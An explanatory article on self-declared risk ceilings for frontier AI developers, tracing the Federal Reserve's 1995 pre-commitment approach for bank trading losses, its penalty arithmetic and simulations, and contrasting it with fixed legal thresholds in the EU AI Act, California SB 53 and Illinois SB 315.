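# Self-declared risk ceilings and capital-style pre-commitments for frontier AI developers

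## What a self-declared risk ceiling is

A self-declared risk ceiling is a limit on harm or loss that a firm declares it will not exceed over a stated period. The firm chooses the limit, commits resources against it and faces a penalty if the harm or loss exceeds it. The idea comes from bank regulation. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) proposed it for trading losses as the "pre-commitment approach". It could also apply to frontier AI developers, the few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

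A developer knows far more about its systems than the regulator does. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the things providers usually keep private include the choice of datasets, the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training procedure. Without direct access to the model, an outsider can only infer compliance statistically, from the model's behaviour on a finite set of test cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers and researchers find developers' own safety claims difficult or impossible to check while development stays opaque.

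One way round this is to ask the developer. AI companies are often in the best position to identify cost-effective ways of reducing risk, according to LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal research institute's comment on California's plans. The same knowledge ought to help them estimate how bad an accident could be. But a developer has good reason to give a low figure, because a high one brings closer supervision and a larger reserve. Without a penalty for a wrong answer, the developer would lose nothing by understating the danger, so the scheme adds one.

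### The four parts of the scheme

A declared ceiling consists of a number, a period and a definition of the harm that counts. The period matters as much as the number, since a ceiling of a billion dollars of damage in a year differs greatly from a billion in a decade. The Federal Reserve suggested three or six months for banks, depending on how closely the regulator could watch a bank's trading and how fast it could force the bank to cut its positions. There is no such natural period for AI, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and harm may follow years later.

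The next element is the resources committed against the ceiling. A bank commits capital, which is owners' money that absorbs losses before anyone else bears them. For an AI developer, "capital" can mean any resource set aside to pay for harm, such as cash in a trust, a bond or an insurance policy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows the idea of a capital buffer from banking, but uses more testing, independent audits, network isolation and limits on a model's tools in place of money. These measures tighten as the model's computing power, autonomy and reach grow. They may well make an accident less likely, but they cannot pay a victim, so they serve only part of the purpose of bank capital.

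The regulator also needs to be able to observe a breach, which occurs when the realised loss or harm exceeds the declared ceiling. A bank's accounts provide most of the necessary information, although even for banks the Federal Reserve asked whether trading profits and losses were transparent enough for supervisors to identify breaches reliably. With AI, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to a particular model and quantify it.

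The last element is the penalty, which in the Federal Reserve's analysis should rise with the gap between the loss and the ceiling. In its simplest form, the firm pays r × (L − C) when the loss L exceeds the ceiling C, and nothing otherwise, where r is the penalty rate for each dollar of excess. With a ceiling of $100 million, a loss of $160 million and a rate of 50 cents, the firm pays $30 million on top of the loss itself. A higher ceiling ties up more money and a lower one raises the expected penalty, so the firm has to weigh the two costs using what it knows about its own risks.

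### A bank example

A bank's trading book is the collection of securities and other contracts that it holds in order to trade them. If the book loses more than $100 million in only one quarter out of a hundred, its value at risk (VaR) at 99 percent over one quarter is $100 million. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Despite its name, it does not measure the most that the bank can lose. The loss in that one quarter might be $105 million or $900 million, and the VaR would be the same.

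Suppose the owners put $100 million of capital behind the book. If the book loses $60 million, their capital covers the whole loss. If it loses $160 million, their capital is used up and the remaining $60 million falls first on the rest of the bank, then perhaps on its lenders or the public fund that insures its deposits.

If the traders double every position, profits in good quarters double, and so does the one-in-a-hundred loss, to $200 million. If the owners still have only $100 million at stake, they keep all of the extra profit and pass on much of the extra loss. This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. The term is most familiar from insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a firm has less reason to take care once the insurer carries the risk, and that the effect grows with the coverage.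 Something similar happens without insurance when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages it owes.

If a regulator required capital equal to whatever VaR the bank reports, the bank would gain by still reporting $100 million after doubling its positions, and the regulator might take a long time to find out. Losses should exceed an accurate VaR, which counts as a breach, once in twenty-five years on average. If quarters are independent, an honest bank has a 67 percent chance of getting through ten years without a breach, and a bank that breaches three times as often as it admits still has a 30 percent chance. Backtests compare past risk estimates with the losses that followed, and this is why the Federal Reserve put little trust in them to catch banks that substantially understate extreme losses. With a self-declared ceiling, the regulator charges the bank for a breach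 without having to prove that the bank's model was wrong, and the prospect of the charge is supposed to keep the declaration honest.

### Ceilings in money and in other units

A ceiling stated in money is the easiest to enforce, because the same figure sets the size of the reserve and the threshold from which the penalty is calculated. Ceilings can also use other units, but each unit changes what counts as a breach.

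| Unit | What the developer would declare | When a breach occurs | What a penalty would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Damage of no more than, say, $2 billion in a year | Damage passes $2 billion | A rate for each dollar of excess |
| Deaths or injuries | A maximum number of people killed or seriously hurt | The count passes the maximum | A sum for each death or injury |
| Incidents | A maximum number of, say, break-ins by the developer's AI agents | The count passes the maximum | A way to weigh trivial incidents against grave ones |
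| Capabilities | No release of a model with a stated dangerous ability | Tests find that ability in a released model | A sum that does not depend on any loss |

Developers already declare limits in terms of capabilities. Under the commitments of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies define their own thresholds of intolerable risk and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the safety policies of twelve developers. These policies contain capability thresholds, points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A developer can reach such a threshold before anyone has come to harm, which is an advantage over a ceiling set in money. But under the Seoul commitments, each developer assesses whether its own risks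 stay below the line, and no money backs the promise.

Some proposals set limits in both dollars and casualties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would let the government ask a judge to halt a model that could foreseeably, and soon, cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law would fix this threshold for every firm, but a self-declared ceiling could also use separate figures for damage and casualties. The developer would then not have to convert deaths into a sum of money when declaring its ceiling, though the regulator would still face that problem when setting a fine for exceeding the casualty figure.

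### How an AI harm differs from a trading loss

A trading loss falls first on the bank that made the trade, and its owners would want to avoid most such losses even without a regulator. Harm from an AI model falls largely on other people. The developer bears it only to the extent that courts, contracts or statutes require, and nobody can currently say with confidence how far that is. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few legal precedents settle who owes damages for a rogue agent, partly because both the developer and the user who deploys the system shape its behaviour. Contracts shift some of the cost away from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the preceding twelve months, except for intellectual property claims, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from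 AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A ceiling for AI would therefore have to specify whose harm counts, and how much of it counts against the developer when a customer gave the instructions.

The frequency of observations also differs. A bank can value its trading book daily, so it collects hundreds of observations a year, even if few are extreme. AI incidents are fairly common, but the large ones that a ceiling is meant for have not happened. CSIS cites a Stanford count of 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 2024. Baker Botts finds no case of damage above $1 billion or of widespread deaths in the incident reports that leading developers have recently disclosed. Small incidents are also a poor guide to large ones, because thousands of unrelated companies may run the same model and one defect could affect all of them at once.

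AI losses are also harder to measure than trading losses, which are already sums of money. To show how widely AI losses vary, CSIS lists an 812 Canadian dollar loss over Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are different kinds of event, so the list overstates the spread within any one kind, but an insurer setting a premium faces much the same mixture. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged in October 2025 that generative AI fails several standard tests of insurability outright, and CSIS names the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information among them. The maximum possible loss is close to the figure a developer would have to declare. The developer might still be able to estimate it, since it has information that insurers lack, but a regulator would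 have no outside estimate against which to check the declaration.

Money can fully cover a bank's trading loss. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, objects that insurance, bonds and capital requirements all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody can do for a catastrophic or existential harm. The article concludes that only licensing, testing before deployment and a legal power to halt the activity will work. The objection is hard to answer for a disaster that leaves nobody to compensate. It has less force against smaller harms, such as a wave of fraud or a hospital shutdown, for which courts do award damages. It also leaves out the other purpose of a ceiling, which is to change what the developer does before any accident. A ceiling can do this only while the developer expects to be solvent and to pay.

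### Who should set the limit

People who agree that AI developers should face a limit still disagree about who should set it. Some would leave it to the firm, which knows its own systems best, and rely on a penalty to keep it honest. Others want the government to set it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) states that "The state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". A compromise accepts the firm's own estimate but has the regulator set a floor below which the requirement cannot fall. Still others would leave the limit to insurers and investors, who would charge more for greater danger. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would put the developers' own money at stake. These camps disagree on three questions: whether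 firms can judge their own worst case, what penalty would hold them to their estimate, and whether they could pay it and a government would enforce it. The answers depend on one another, because a severe penalty cannot get an accurate estimate from a firm that does not know its worst case, and an accurate estimate gives little protection if the firm goes bankrupt before it pays.

### What the law requires at present

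As of late November 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require AI developers to declare a risk ceiling or to hold capital against one. In the United States, the new state laws concern disclosure and process. *United States*, a survey of the new requirements by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a California act, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Mehta's summary, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. These duties also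 involve no financial reserve.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments and existing liability law. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would add independent audits, incident reporting and ways to suspend a dangerous system, but Tam notes that none has become law. On October 7, Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat's draft would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Easier lawsuits might raise the cost of causing harm, but they would not by themselves oblige a developer to estimate the harm beforehand or set money aside for it.

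California may move first. The recommendations the governor released on November 18 would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*) and have the state license the auditors who test AI models. Faster reports and licensed auditors would help a regulator observe a breach, but the published list includes neither a declared ceiling nor a capital requirement. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported on November 26 that the governor has since had legislation drafted and wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7.

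## The case for letting the firm set its own ceiling

On July 25, 1995, the Federal Reserve published two ideas for making banks hold capital against trading losses. One was a draft rule based on the work of the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors. A bank would calculate its value at risk to a common standard and hold a multiple of the result. The other was a request for comments on the pre-commitment approach, in which the bank would choose how much capital to hold. The Federal Reserve asked thirteen questions about this approach and admitted that it had not yet worked out many of the practical details.

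### How the 1995 proposal worked

A bank would state how much capital it wanted to hold against trading losses and commit to keeping its total trading loss over the coming period below that amount. The regulator would choose the length of the period, probably three or six months. At the end of each period, the bank could raise or lower the amount for the next.

Supervisors could question the figure. They might ask managers how they would keep losses within it, and expect to see documents on the bank's risk models, trading limits and plans for an unexpected loss. The Board insisted that management would remain responsible for holding enough capital after such a review, even if the bank needed more than a regulatory minimum would have required.

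At the end of the period, the regulator would compare the loss with the commitment and penalise the bank for any excess. The Board thought fines would work especially well because their cost is clear, and it suggested that insured banks might pay them into the deposit insurance fund. It also considered extra capital charges and restrictions on future trading. Restrictions can be expensive too, since a trading desk that has to forgo profitable business still has overheads and may lose its best traders to competitors.

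Banks would have to be reasonably certain that a breach would lead to the penalty. The Board still wanted the right to suspend penalties when extreme price movements reflected instability in the whole economy, so that banks would keep trading in markets that were short of buyers. It ruled out suspending a penalty merely because the cost to one bank would be very high. Investors might add some discipline if the commitments were public. News of a breach could lower a bank's share price and raise its borrowing costs, which might tempt banks to declare more than they needed. But a very high figure could make analysts and rating agencies think the bank was taking large risks.

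### Why the bank should name the figure

The main reason to let a bank set its own ceiling is that it knows more about its risks than the regulator does. The Chicago Fed paper *Bank Capital for Market Risk* (1996) explains what happens when a regulator sets capital requirements without this knowledge. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed dividing trading assets into classes and requiring a fixed amount of capital for each. All shares carried the same requirement, so a bank could move into riskier shares without holding more capital. Finer classes would reduce the problem, but the regulator did not have the resources to administer rules as detailed as the banks' own models.

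Letting the bank use its own model gives the regulator the benefit of the bank's expertise, but it does not ensure that the bank reports honestly. The Chicago Fed warned that a bank might keep two models, an up-to-date one for managing its risks and one built to the regulator's specification that produced the lowest possible capital requirement. The regulator would have essentially no way to check whether the reported figure was the one management relied on.

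Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, distinguish between a hard and a soft link from a bank's exposure to its capital. With a hard link, the regulator's formula determines how much capital a given exposure requires. With a soft link, the bank chooses both its exposure and its capital, and the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to keep them in proportion. The regulator then does not have to estimate the risk of the trading book or approve the bank's model.

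A self-declared figure can also take account of how well the bank reacts to trouble. The bank can declare a lower figure if its controls are good, but has to declare a higher one if they are poor. A standard VaR calculation leaves this out because it assumes the portfolio stays the same for the whole period. A bank that notices its losses early and can sell quickly will lose less than a bank with the same portfolio whose reports reach management a week late. The Board thought the ability to react was critical, because it expected some losses to exceed anything the models had predicted.

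A bank would lose money if its estimate was too high or too low, so it would have a reason to invest in better estimates. Banks liked the freedom the approach would give them but complained that a fine would arrive just after a large loss. The Chicago Fed answered that many private contracts do the same thing, such as loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's condition worsens.

### How the firm chooses its ceiling

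The argument that a penalty can produce an honest figure is a piece of mathematics, and quite a short one. Let C again be the ceiling, L the loss and r the penalty rate, and let k be the cost of holding one dollar of capital for the period. The firm does not know L in advance, but it has a view of how likely each size of loss is. It chooses C to make the following sum as small as possible:

kC + r × E[max(L − C, 0)]

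The first term is the cost of the capital. In the second, max(L − C, 0) is the part of the loss above the ceiling, or zero if the loss stays below it. E means the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability.

Raising the ceiling by a dollar costs the firm k. It saves r dollars if the loss turns out to exceed the ceiling and nothing if it does not, so the average saving is r × P(L > C), where P(L > C) is the probability of a breach. The firm gains by raising the ceiling for as long as the saving is larger than the cost, and should stop when they are equal:

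P(L > C) = k / r

The Federal Reserve Board said that a bank managed as a going concern would set the marginal cost of capital equal to the expected cost of the penalty. Kobayakawa (1998), in *Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking*, derives the same condition from the model behind the Board's proposal.

Suppose capital costs 2 percent a quarter and the penalty is two dollars for each dollar of excess. Then k/r is 0.02/2, and the firm chooses a ceiling it has a 1 percent chance of breaching. At a lower ceiling, with a 3 percent chance of a breach, another $1 million of capital would cost $20,000 for the quarter and save $60,000 in penalties on average. At a higher ceiling, with a 0.3 percent chance, the same $1 million would save only $6,000. A regulator who wanted breaches to be ten times rarer would raise the penalty rate from 2 to 20.

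The ratio k/r contains nothing about the firm's own risks. The regulator can therefore announce a penalty rate without knowing those risks, and then read the declared ceiling as the firm's own estimate of the loss that it has a k/r chance of exceeding. Take again the bank whose one-in-a-hundred quarterly loss rose from $100 million to $200 million when its traders doubled their positions. If its quarterly results follow a bell curve centred on zero, these are the costs it can expect from three possible declarations:

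| Declared ceiling | Cost of capital | Expected penalty | Total for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2.0 million | $10.4 million | $12.4 million |
| $200 million | $4.0 million | $0.6 million | $4.6 million |
| $300 million | $6.0 million | about $0.01 million | $6.0 million |

If the bank keeps its old figure, it saves $2 million in capital and pays almost $10 million more in expected penalties. Under a formula based on reported VaR, the bank would have benefited from the same understatement until a backtest revealed it.

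Kobayakawa shows that a bank with more variable returns may choose to hold less capital, so a higher ceiling does not always mean a riskier firm in the usual sense. For instance, one bank might gain or lose $50 million each quarter with equal probability, while another breaks even in 49 quarters out of 50 and loses $120 million in the other. The first bank's results vary more, but with the same k and r it would declare $50 million and the second would declare $120 million. Kobayakawa treats this as a defect because he wants riskier banks to hold more capital. A regulator who cares mainly about rare, large losses might be happy with it.

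But if the second bank expected its bad quarter only once in 200, it would declare zero, because an extra dollar of capital would cost it 2 cents and save it 1 cent on average, however large the loss might be. The scheme therefore gets the firm to reveal the loss it expects to exceed with a certain probability, rather than its worst case. The regulator chooses that probability by setting the penalty rate.

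The derivation also assumes that the firm will survive to pay the penalty and that the regulator knows k approximately. Later work found that no single penalty rate suits every bank, because banks differ in their cost of capital and in the investments open to them.

### Kupiec and O'Brien's simulated banks

Kupiec and O'Brien, the two Federal Reserve economists who devised the approach, later tested it in a model of a whole bank, including its loans and insured deposits (*The Pre-Commitment Approach*, 1997). Their analysis is easier to follow if you think of deposit insurance as a put option, a contract that pays its holder when the value of something falls below an agreed level. If a bank's assets fall too far below what it owes its depositors, the owners can walk away and leave the insurer to cover the gap. Options become more valuable as the underlying asset becomes more volatile. So if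 the insurer charges every bank the same premium, a bank's owners can make their insurance worth more by taking more risk, which is the moral hazard that capital rules are meant to counter.

The pre-commitment penalty is in effect a put option in the opposite direction, which the bank gives to the regulator. It pays out when the trading book falls below its starting value minus the commitment. If the bank commits $100 million against a $500 million book, the strike price is $400 million. If the book is worth $340 million at the end of the quarter, the bank owes $60 million times the penalty rate. A riskier book makes this obligation more costly, which offsets some of what the owners gain from the insurance. A larger commitment lowers the strike price and makes the obligation cheaper.

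Each simulated bank can take up to 200 in insured deposits, in unspecified units, and pays an insurance premium of 1.93. If it survives, its business is worth another 40 to the owners. They can leave up to 27 of their own money in the bank or pay it out to themselves. The bank then chooses among three loans, risk-free bonds and a risky security whose expected return is only fair compensation for its risk. Almost the only reason to buy this security is to make the deposit insurance more valuable.

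Kupiec and O'Brien gave the bank three alternative sets of loans. The loans in set A are fairly safe. Set B includes two very risky ones, one of them highly profitable, and set C consists of rather risky loans. For each set they worked out the strategy that was best for the owners and what the deposit insurance was then worth to them, after subtracting the expected penalties:

| Loan set | No penalty | Penalty rate 1 | Penalty rate 2 |
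|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B | 9.41 | 6.04 | 1.15 |
| C | 5.74 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

With set A, the bank keeps its 27 of capital, makes all three loans and buys none of the risky security, even without a penalty. With set B and no penalty, the owners take out all their money, make the two riskiest loans and put 68 into the security. They do the same at a penalty rate of 1, and the insurance is worth less to them only because they now expect to pay fines. The decision is close, though, because their shares are worth 54.91 with the gamble and 54.86 with the best strategy that avoids the security. At a rate of 2 they leave the 27 in the bank, replace one of the risky loans with a larger and safer one, and give up the security. With set C, a rate of 1 is enough to make the bank give up the security, keep its capital and make all three loans.

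The economists also combined the same loans into a system of twelve banks. Without a penalty, the deposit insurance was worth 69.01 more to the banks than they paid in premiums. A penalty rate of 1 reduced this subsidy to 21.24, a rate of 2 to 10.66 and a rate of 3 to 9.89. At a rate of 1, the insurer saved 47.77, while the shareholders lost only 22.07. The difference came from banks that became less likely to fall into financial distress or made worthwhile loans they had previously passed up in order to gamble.

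The penalty hardly affected two of the banks, which the average does not show. At a rate of 3, they accounted for about 70 percent of the insurance value remaining in the system. Each lent only 50 and put 143 into the risky security. One had held 118 of the security with no penalty and held more at a rate of 1, perhaps because a bank that fails does not pay the fine, and a bigger gamble makes failure more likely. Kupiec and O'Brien concluded that banks like these would need more direct regulation of their trading.

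The simulations are better evidence that a penalty can reduce risk than that it can reveal how much risk a bank is taking. The banks that gave up the security committed nothing, since they had no trading risk left, while the banks that kept gambling had already paid out the money they might have committed. In a further simulation, where the bank could also profit from market-making (buying and selling securities for customers), it committed its entire capital of 27. A regulator would have seen declarations of either zero or everything the bank had, and would have learned little about how much the bank thought it could lose.

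The results also did not come from real banks, and the pilot of 1996 and 1997 could not fill that gap. Parkinson (1998), in *Commentary*, noted that no participant lost money over a full quarter. The best support from outside the Board is also theoretical. Marshall and Venkataraman (1997), in *Bank Capital Standards for Market Risk*, compared pre-commitment with ordinary capital requirements by adding up the benefits to banks and households. Pre-commitment did better in most reasonable versions of their model. The best penalty was less than 5 percent of the excess loss for banks with a valuable business to lose, but could be more than 30 percent for banks with little to lose. Those banks still preferred that penalty to the best fixed requirement, which could be over 80 percent of the trading portfolio.

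These penalties are far below the rates of 1 to 3 that Kupiec and O'Brien tried. Part of the gap may arise because Marshall and Venkataraman assumed that the regulator can see how valuable the bank's business is and how good its loans are, and can set the penalty to match. Prescott (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, was less favourable: he found the proposed fines inefficient and thought they might have to be high.

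### Banks that gamble everything

Kupiec and O'Brien consider a bank that can raise new capital for free and buy securities as risky as it likes. Their first proposition is that the amount of risk this bank will want depends on the value of its business and on the loans available to it. Their second is that pre-commitment can work for such a bank only if some of those loans are worth more than they cost to make.

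For example, suppose a bank with no profitable loans bets its depositors' 200 on the riskiest security it can find. If the bet succeeds, there is no loss and no fine. If it loses 150, the bank cannot repay its depositors and fails, and the owners forfeit a business worth 40. They would forfeit the same 40 whether the fine were 150 or 1,500, so the size of the fine doesn't affect whether they make the bet. The bank's only other sensible strategy is to put the deposits into risk-free bonds, in which case it never pays a fine.

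Profitable loans give the bank an alternative to gambling with everything. Its owners may prefer to make the loans, even though this leaves less money for the security and makes the deposit insurance less valuable to them. Such a bank can suffer trading losses and survive, in which case it has to pay. The business worth 40 has a similar effect because the owners keep it only if the bank stays solvent.

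Real banks cannot raise capital for free or take unlimited risk, and Kupiec and O'Brien argue that these limits make the approach more effective. But the two stubborn banks in the simulation show that the limits do not remove the problem. The Board recognised that a bank might ignore a penalty it would face only when insolvent, and asked whether it should restrict the approach to adequately or well capitalised banks. Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre-Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, concluded more harshly that the approach works when banks have unlimited capital and so cannot fail, which is when it is not needed. That seems too strong, because many banks have enough to lose that a fine matters but could still fail. Restricting the approach to healthy banks would be most useful if regulators could tell when a bank was about to become unhealthy.

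People within a bank also have different interests. Shareholders pay the fine, but the positions are chosen by traders and managers, whose pay cannot go below zero. Daripa and Varotto find that shareholders can solve this with a suitable contract if managers care only about money. If managers also want to become stars by making spectacular profits, tighter control costs shareholders some of their own profit, so they settle for less control and accept some chance of very large losses. Daripa and Varotto argue that a hard link avoids this because the formula limits the position whatever the manager wants.

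Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official, doubted that a formula would do any better. A VaR rule would not have saved Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, because the positions that ruined it were hidden from the calculation. But Daripa and Varotto had explicitly excluded hidden positions and were writing about managers who take too much risk legally. Parkinson's more general point is stronger, that a formula limits the risk it measures, and a manager who wants to gamble can look for risks it measures badly.

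### The same argument for AI developers

Phillips (1997), then a Federal Reserve governor, suspected that schemes of this kind could be used in many areas of bank regulation beyond trading losses. More recently, *Applying the Pre-Commitment Approach to Bottom-Up Stress Tests* (Casellina, Pandolfo and Quagliariello, 2020) applies the approach to exercises in which banks estimate how they would fare in an economic crisis. It too assumes that the authorities may lack information that the banks have. All of this work is about finance. The version for AI developers given here reconstructs how the same argument would apply to them, and is not a published proposal.

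One argument for letting the firm set its own ceiling is that fixed lines go out of date quickly. A legal threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measures an input. If a better method lets a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, the threshold no longer covers the models legislators had in mind until they amend it. A declared ceiling comes up for renewal at the end of every period, and the developer has to account for the new method as soon as it affects the harm its models could do. In 1995, the Board similarly argued that capital rules for banks had to remain compatible with risk management as it improved.

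A compute threshold also ignores safeguards. Suppose two developers train equally large models. One runs its model on its own servers, watches for misuse and can cut off a customer within minutes. The other publishes the weights and cannot control how they are used. The threshold treats both developers alike, just as the Basel Committee's fixed charge treated safe and risky shares alike. It therefore gives neither a reason to spend money on monitoring. Under a self-declared ceiling, the first developer could justify a lower figure. It knows how quickly its staff respond to alerts, how often its filters fail and what its testers got the model to do, all of which an outsider would struggle to establish.

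Suppose capital costs a developer 10 percent a year and the penalty rate is 10, so the developer chooses a ceiling it has a 1 percent chance of breaching each year. If that ceiling is $2 billion, the capital behind it costs $200 million a year. A safeguard that let the developer lower the ceiling to $1 billion at the same risk of a breach would save $100 million a year. The developer would gain by installing the safeguard if it cost less than that, even if the regulator did not know it existed.

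Developers that signed the Seoul commitments have already accepted part of the idea, since they define their own thresholds of intolerable risk. Pre-commitment would attach money and a penalty to a judgement they say they are making anyway. Because management would have set the ceiling, it could not defend itself by pointing to a government test that the model had passed.

The bank design needs at least one change. Unlike a bank with a trading loss, a developer may escape much of the cost of the harm it causes. A $2 billion ceiling would then let it do $2 billion of damage to other people for the cost of holding the capital. The committed money would therefore have to compensate the victims of harm below the ceiling. But if victims could claim nothing beyond that money, a higher ceiling would mean paying more compensation, which gives the developer a new reason to declare a low one. It would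 then choose a ceiling where P(L > C) = k / (r − 1). At a penalty rate of 10, the chance of a breach rises only from 1 to 1.1 percent. At a rate of 2 it doubles from 5 to 10 percent, and at a rate of 1 or less the developer would declare nothing.

The weaknesses of the bank scheme would carry over too. Kupiec and O'Brien warn that a capital rule for trading alone may lead a bank to move the same risk into its loans. A ceiling that counted cyberattacks but not fraud would similarly let a developer shift risk into fraud. The star trader's likely counterpart is a research leader who wants to be first with a new ability and will not personally pay the fine. A company that has staked everything on winning a race also has less to lose from a penalty than one with a profitable business to protect.

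The most serious difficulty concerns very rare disasters. Suppose a developer believes that its models have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and will otherwise do no harm. If capital costs 10 percent a year and the penalty rate is 10, the developer would declare a ceiling of zero, because a 0.1 percent risk of the fine costs less on average than holding capital every year. It would be following the scheme correctly, but the regulator would learn nothing about the possible disaster. To make the developer declare the $50 billion, the penalty rate would have to be above roughly 100, which means a fine of about $5 trillion if the disaster happened under a ceiling of zero. A developer that could not pay that much would be like the bank that bets all its deposits, and raising the rate further would not change what it declared.

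## The case for limits fixed in advance by public authority

Making developers pay for harm works only if they have the money and money can make up for the harm. No company could pay a $5 trillion fine, and a fine of any size would come too late for people already killed in an AI disaster. Supporters of limits set by public authority argue that where either condition fails, limits must apply before developers act, and developers should not choose those limits themselves.

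### Harms that nobody can undo or pay for

A larger reserve or an insurance policy might be enough if a developer merely lacks the money, but no reserve would be enough for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people could no longer control. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, raises two problems with relying on lawsuits: the damage may be irreversible by the time a court has worked out what went wrong, and a developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway will give little weight to the lawsuits that would follow.

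Suppose a company worth $500 billion can release a model that would add $10 billion to its value but has a 1 percent chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice what the release is worth. But the owners can lose no more than the $500 billion, so their expected loss is only about $5 billion, and they gain by going ahead. A higher penalty rate would not deter them, just as it would not deter the bank that bets all its deposits. A rule against releasing such a model might, because the company would break it on the day of the release, while it was still solvent, and the government could act without waiting for the damage.

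An article in Common Dreams also argues for public limits on the basis of company law. Limited liability, which caps a shareholder's loss at the sum invested, is a privilege granted by the state. The article justifies it on the grounds that insurance, regulation or compensation will take care of the harm companies do to others. That justification fails for a catastrophe, and the public "bears the catastrophic risk without ever having been asked". How much risk to accept is therefore a political question, and a company has no special right to answer it just because it knows its models best. OpenAI accepts this in principle in its blueprint for a federal law, examined by Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which leaves the final decision on the rules to democratic governments.

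The government still has to decide where to set the limit, and it has less information than the developer. A limit of zero risk would forbid every release, so the government has to choose both a size of harm and a probability.

### Equal treatment, simple checks and competition

Under self-declared ceilings, two developers with equally dangerous models could declare limits of $500 million and $5 billion. The money available to a victim would then depend on which company's model did the damage. A fixed limit gives everyone the same protection and puts the same demands on every developer. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), specific rules are also easier to enforce than general principles and give companies more certainty.

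Fixed limits can use quantities that an outsider can check. An auditor can read a company's revenue from its accounts, and can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. A developer's declared worst case is much harder to check before something goes wrong. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires officials reviewing its definitions to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, according to the unofficial copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

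Competition may also reward the developer that declares the lowest ceiling. For the developer in the earlier example, with a 10 percent cost of capital and a penalty rate of 10, an honest ceiling of $2 billion costs $200 million a year. A rival with the same risks that declares $500 million pays only $50 million, which leaves it $150 million more each year for chips and staff. The rival loses on average, because its expected fines rise by more than it saves. But if its yearly chance of a breach is 5 percent, it has a 77 percent chance of avoiding a fine for five years, and by then it may have taken the honest developer's customers. Investors who think only one or two developers will survive might prefer that gamble.

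Thomas sees this pressure in the industry's voluntary promises. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI shortened its pre-release testing. Neither promise carried a fine, so the two cases are weaker evidence about ceilings with a penalty. Thomas proposes holding every developer to the same standard, so that none falls behind by taking care.

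Legal limits help only among developers within the law's reach. Common Dreams answers the objection that China would race ahead by arguing that treaties have solved such problems before, and that inspectors could monitor the few factories that make advanced chips and the huge data centres that use them. So far the United States and China have agreed only on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

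### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act has applied its duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These laws draw fixed thresholds, lines that are the same for every firm, in different units:

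| Threshold | Figure | What it measures | How a developer can stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations (EU) or 10²⁶ (California, Illinois) | The calculation used to train a model | Train more efficiently, or combine several smaller models |
| Revenue | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates (California, Illinois) | The size of the business | Live on investors' money and sell little |
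| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (California, Illinois) | How bad an accident could be | Conclude that the risk is not foreseeable or not material |

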